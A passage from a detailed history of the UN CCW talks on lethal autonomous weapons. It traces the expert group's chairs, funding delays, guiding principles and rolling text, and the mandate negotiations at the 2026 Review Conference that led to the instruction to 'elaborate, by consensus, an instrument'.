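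The Campaign and the British organisation Article 36 said that earlier GGEs had led to new protocols. This was true of the group on explosive remnants of war, but the groups on anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions had ended without one. Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) therefore made a more cautious claim, that the decision "could represent a shift towards concrete action".

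Article 36 was more concerned with how the group would use its time. It wanted governments to decide what meaningful human control requires and then prohibit any system that doesn't meet those requirements. Countries with and without advanced weapons programmes could discuss this as equals, and a standard for human control would still apply when the technology changed, whereas a definition based on technology might soon be out of date. The proposal directly challenged the approach that China and the EU had just proposed. It also offered a way round Russia's objection, since governments can discuss what people must do without first agreeing on how to define the weapons.

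Ray Acheson of WILPF, the least impressed of the campaigners, judged in *Need more than “slow but steady” when lives are at stake* (2016) that the parties had taken "the most minimal steps possible" on every issue before them. She was comparing the week's results with the wars in Syria and Yemen, and Aleppo was falling as the delegates met. Almost any decision about future meetings would look inadequate by that standard. She still wanted campaigners to use the new group to push for negotiations.

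Just Security's analyst expected little from the group. The parties had agreed only to keep talking, the analyst wrote, and without some catastrophe involving an autonomous system, the group was unlikely to recommend negotiations in 2017. More meetings in 2018 were more likely. The analyst suggested that supporters of a ban might do better to seek limits on offensive weapons or on weapons designed mainly to target people. They could also leave the CCW, and since most of them were Latin American, the result might be a Mexico City or Rio convention.

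Schörnig (2016) recalled in the HSFK analysis that everyone had felt like celebrating in the end, despite the anxiety beforehand. He was more hopeful than Just Security and saw the decision as encouraging for arms control in general, but he thought the hardest work was still to come. He was especially concerned about verification, which governments had barely discussed. Inspectors can count missiles or tanks, but a weapon's degree of autonomy depends on its software, so two identical-looking drones might operate under very different rules. States with advanced armed forces were unlikely to accept limits unless they could trust their rivals to observe them too. Schörnig therefore advised activists to leave "campaign mode" and take the security concerns of sceptical states seriously.

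## The Indian chair and what the formal group changed

Decision 1 names Amandeep Singh Gill as chair without giving a reason. Gill represented India at the Conference on Disarmament, Geneva's standing forum for arms control negotiations, and had trained as an electronics engineer before he became a diplomat. The informal talks had French and German chairs, and appointing an Indian met Pakistan's request to the parties, backed by China, to rotate the post among the world's regions.

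The parties did care about rotation. They kept Gill on for 2018 "without prejudice to the principle of geographical rotation", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). But that principle could equally have led them to Brazil or South Africa. Pakistan evidently didn't block the request that put its main rival in the chair, though it could have. Decision 1 doesn't record how Pakistan felt about the choice, or whether other countries offered a candidate.

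India was acceptable to both sides of the argument. It had not joined the call for a ban, but it distrusted national weapons reviews, the main alternative, and worried about escalation between similarly armed rivals. It had also told CCW meetings that new rules should not widen the technology gap between states. A government with those views has reason to keep talks going but little reason to hurry them towards a treaty. India remained cautious after Gill left the chair. In November 2023, when a UN General Assembly committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons, India was one of five states that voted against it.

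Gill also sounded cautious when the group's first session opened in November 2017. He told reporters that robots were not taking over the world and that people were still in charge, and he warned against dramatising the subject. He said it would be easy to legislate a ban, but unwise to rush ahead on such a complex matter. Campaigners wanted more urgency, but Gill's approach was consistent with the group's mandate to "explore".

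### The session that never took place

The first session could not be held in April 2017 because the parties had not met the financial conditions for it. The August session was cancelled too, because several states, notably Brazil, had not paid their share of the costs of CCW meetings. On 21 August, the day it was due to open, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk of Tesla and Mustafa Suleyman of Google DeepMind, published an open letter. They praised the choice of Gill, blamed the cancellation on a small number of states that had not paid, and urged governments to redouble their efforts in November.

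Brazil probably did not fall into arrears to delay the group, since it joined the call for a ban that same November. Still, by not paying their dues, a few states had halved the group's meeting time in its first year without having to object to anything.

At their annual meeting on 22–24 November, the parties tried to prevent a repeat. They adopted a financial year that matches the calendar year, budget estimates covering the next two years, and nearly paperless meetings. They also confirmed that states outside the treaty must pay towards any meeting they attend. Even so, the dates of the group's 2018 sessions were still to "be decided in light of the financial situation", according to a footnote to the United Nations report.

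Gill used the delay to circulate a discussion paper in September, which he called "food for thought". In it he asked governments about the technology, its military effects, and the legal and ethical issues. Panels of outside experts then covered the same subjects when the group met on 13–17 November, so the first formal session looked a lot like the informal ones.

Governments brought more proposals. France and Germany suggested a political declaration, which would have no legal force, as a compromise between a treaty and no new rules. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted a legally binding instrument.

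By the end of the week, the group had agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that the group's work should not hamper civilian research. The group called the CCW "an appropriate framework", using the indefinite article that supporters of a ban had fought for in April 2016. It decided to look next at the characteristics of the weapons and at how people and machines interact.

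None of this created new law, and governments could have written most of it in 2014. But they had now adopted a report themselves, and the following week the parties "welcomed" its conclusions. The parties also gave the group another ten days in 2018, with Gill still as chair.

### How the two formats differed

| | Informal meetings, 2014–2016 | Group of Governmental Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Days per year | Four, then five | Usually ten; five in 2017 |
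| Who leads discussion | Invited experts, with delegates responding | The chair and government delegations, with some expert panels |
| Who owns the report | The chair, in a personal capacity | The group |
| Mandate | To discuss questions; in 2016, also to recommend further work | To agree on recommendations; later, to draft text |
| Translation | Not for speakers' papers in general | Key documents, into the UN's official languages |
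| Funding | Contributions from states | Contributions from states |
| Need for consensus | To hold the meeting, and for the 2016 recommendations | For the mandate, the report and every recommendation |

The biggest practical change was in who was responsible for the report. Simon-Michel and Biontino could record what most delegations had told them, and no government had to answer for the result. In the formal group, every government has to accept every sentence. This makes the text weaker, but a government can't easily disown it afterwards, and the next chair can build on it.

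The extra days mattered less, because the group met for no longer in 2017 than the informal meeting had in 2016, and in 2019 the parties allowed it only seven days. Formal status did not secure the funding either. The main drawback of formal status was that a government could now block a whole report by rejecting one phrase, whereas it could only complain about a chair's summary.

### Eleven principles and a deadlock

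Unlike the group behind Protocol V, the group on autonomous weapons has not received a mandate to negotiate in almost ten years.

Gill spent much of 2018 on the dispute over human control. In April he presented a diagram of the points at which people can influence a weapon, from political decisions before its development, through research, testing and training, to its use and the power to abort an attack. Governments could use the diagram to discuss human involvement without choosing between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment. The United States could point to the early stages, while campaigners could point to the last one. Governments could also avoid saying whether a person had to be in charge at that last stage.

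In August 2018 the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". Under these, humanitarian law applies to the weapons, people remain responsible for using them, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Others cover reviews of new weapons and the risk of terrorists acquiring them. In 2019, under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, the group added an eleventh principle, that people and machines may interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life, much as Gill had suggested in his diagram. The parties endorsed all eleven that November.

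The principles were the group's main achievement in its early years, and they would have been hard to produce through a purely informal process. However, they are not binding and mostly restate existing law. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the group negotiate a binding instrument, but Russia, the United States and several others opposed this.

The Sixth Review Conference, on 13–17 December 2021, was the first real chance to change the mandate. A few days earlier, the group had ended its last session of the year without agreeing on substantive recommendations. Many parties wanted to start negotiations, but others, including Russia, the United States and India, did not.

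The conference therefore told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The group could take into account "the example of existing protocols". Supporters of a treaty could use that phrase to propose one, but "possible measures" also covered guidelines and exchanges of good practice. The parties again required the group to follow the April 2016 recommendations, so after five years of work the original terms still applied alongside the new ones.

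### The rolling text

In November 2023 the parties went further and asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, called this "a carefully crafted formula". The word "instrument" implied a single document at the end of the process, which the earlier terms "options" and "possible measures" had not. "Without prejudging its nature" meant that the document might still be voluntary.

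Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, put the elements into a "rolling text" and revised it as governments commented. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from November 2024 and revisions in March, May and September 2025. He divided the text into "boxes", each covering one part of a possible instrument, so that a dispute over one did not stop work on the others.

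Reaching Critical Will reported in *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) that delegates at the September 2025 session were still debating how to characterise the weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. The phrase combined the American term, "judgment", with the campaigners' term, "control", and the argument about its meaning was much the same as in 2014.

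Even so, Brazil told the session on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". By September 2026 more than seventy states had taken that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In most international bodies, support from more than half of the convention's 128 parties would have been enough to start negotiations.

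The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (2026). The most detailed public summary of the report is in the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group described the weapons as lethal combinations of arms and technical components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excluded weapons when the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the moment.

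This was a real improvement on the ten competing definitions of April 2016, but the exclusion is broad. The description does not cover a missile that finds its own way to a target chosen by an officer, and governments can argue about how specific the officer's choice has to be.

The report also lists measures for complying with humanitarian law. States should use the weapons under responsible human command and control, and limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation. Where feasible, they should be able to stop or disable the weapon. They should also guard against biased data and "automation bias", the tendency of operators to trust a machine's judgment too much. The report repeats the statement, made eight years earlier in the first guiding principles, that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

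The International Committee of the Red Cross thought this was not enough. In a working paper summarised by 日本時事新聞, it observed that governments had not agreed on any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed the general principles of humanitarian law. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support in the group but did not appear in the final report. A chair writing in a personal capacity could have recorded that support.

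### The wording of 21 November 2026

States had three rival plans to consider when the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, as described in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on new protocols, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol in 2028.

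The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued governments could revise such a document more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces used them properly.

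Supporters of a treaty had just won a vote in New York by a large margin. On 29 October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering these weapons. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China. The vote showed broad political support, as Løvold (2026) says in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, but the resolution did not specify a binding instrument, so a government could vote for it and still prefer guidelines. The General Assembly also decides by majority vote and cannot overrule the CCW's practice of consensus.

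Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted it or the rules of procedure. Delegates negotiated the mandate behind closed doors. The fullest account of the last two days is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He favours a treaty and partly relies on what delegates told him in the corridors, but he gives the successive wordings of the mandate in detail.

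By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon, a new draft contained the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, treaty supporters reduced this to a "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both phrases had been removed. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

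The parties finally agreed on Saturday 21 November that the group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The table shows how much the group's main instruction had changed since 2016.

| Mandate adopted | The group's task | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" | 2017 |
| December 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | 2022 |
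| November 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | 2026 |
| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | 2028 |

The group's task in 2016 was to advise the parties on what they might do, but in 2026 it was to write a document using the elements it had agreed in September. According to 日本時事新聞, the document will set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to the weapons and how states should put them into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, it must recommend what legal status the document should have, including whether the parties should adopt it as a "binding protocol".

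In the 2026 mandate, the parties left open whether the rules would be legally binding, just as they had left open in 2016 whether there should be any rules. They took the 2028 deadline from Schialer's plan and the ten meeting days a year from the American one.

The uncertainty about legal force doesn't rule out a treaty, since the 2002 mandate that led to Protocol V was also only "to negotiate an instrument". The draft on the screen at two in the morning was very close to that wording. "Elaborate" doesn't exclude a treaty either. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention in 2024. But that committee's mandate named a convention as the goal, and in 2002 the main military powers were close to agreement. Russia could have interpreted the verb it refused as loosely as the Americans once interpreted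 "instrument", so its refusal suggests that it doesn't want to come close to agreement.

The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the result as progress, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasised the lack of a firm commitment. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A diplomat from a country that favoured new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

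That diplomat's government also had a veto. Before the conference, the campaign now known as Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". The parties adopted such a mandate, and none of the treaty's supporters blocked it. The supporters presumably judged that two more years of drafting were better than having no group. They had made the same choice in 2016. Løvold concluded that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

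The group is next due to meet on 1–5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September. The UN estimates that the ten days will cost $348,700, and the parties have approved another full-time official to support the work. The group must agree on its 2028 report by consensus, including the recommendation on legal force, and the parties must then also reach consensus to act on it.
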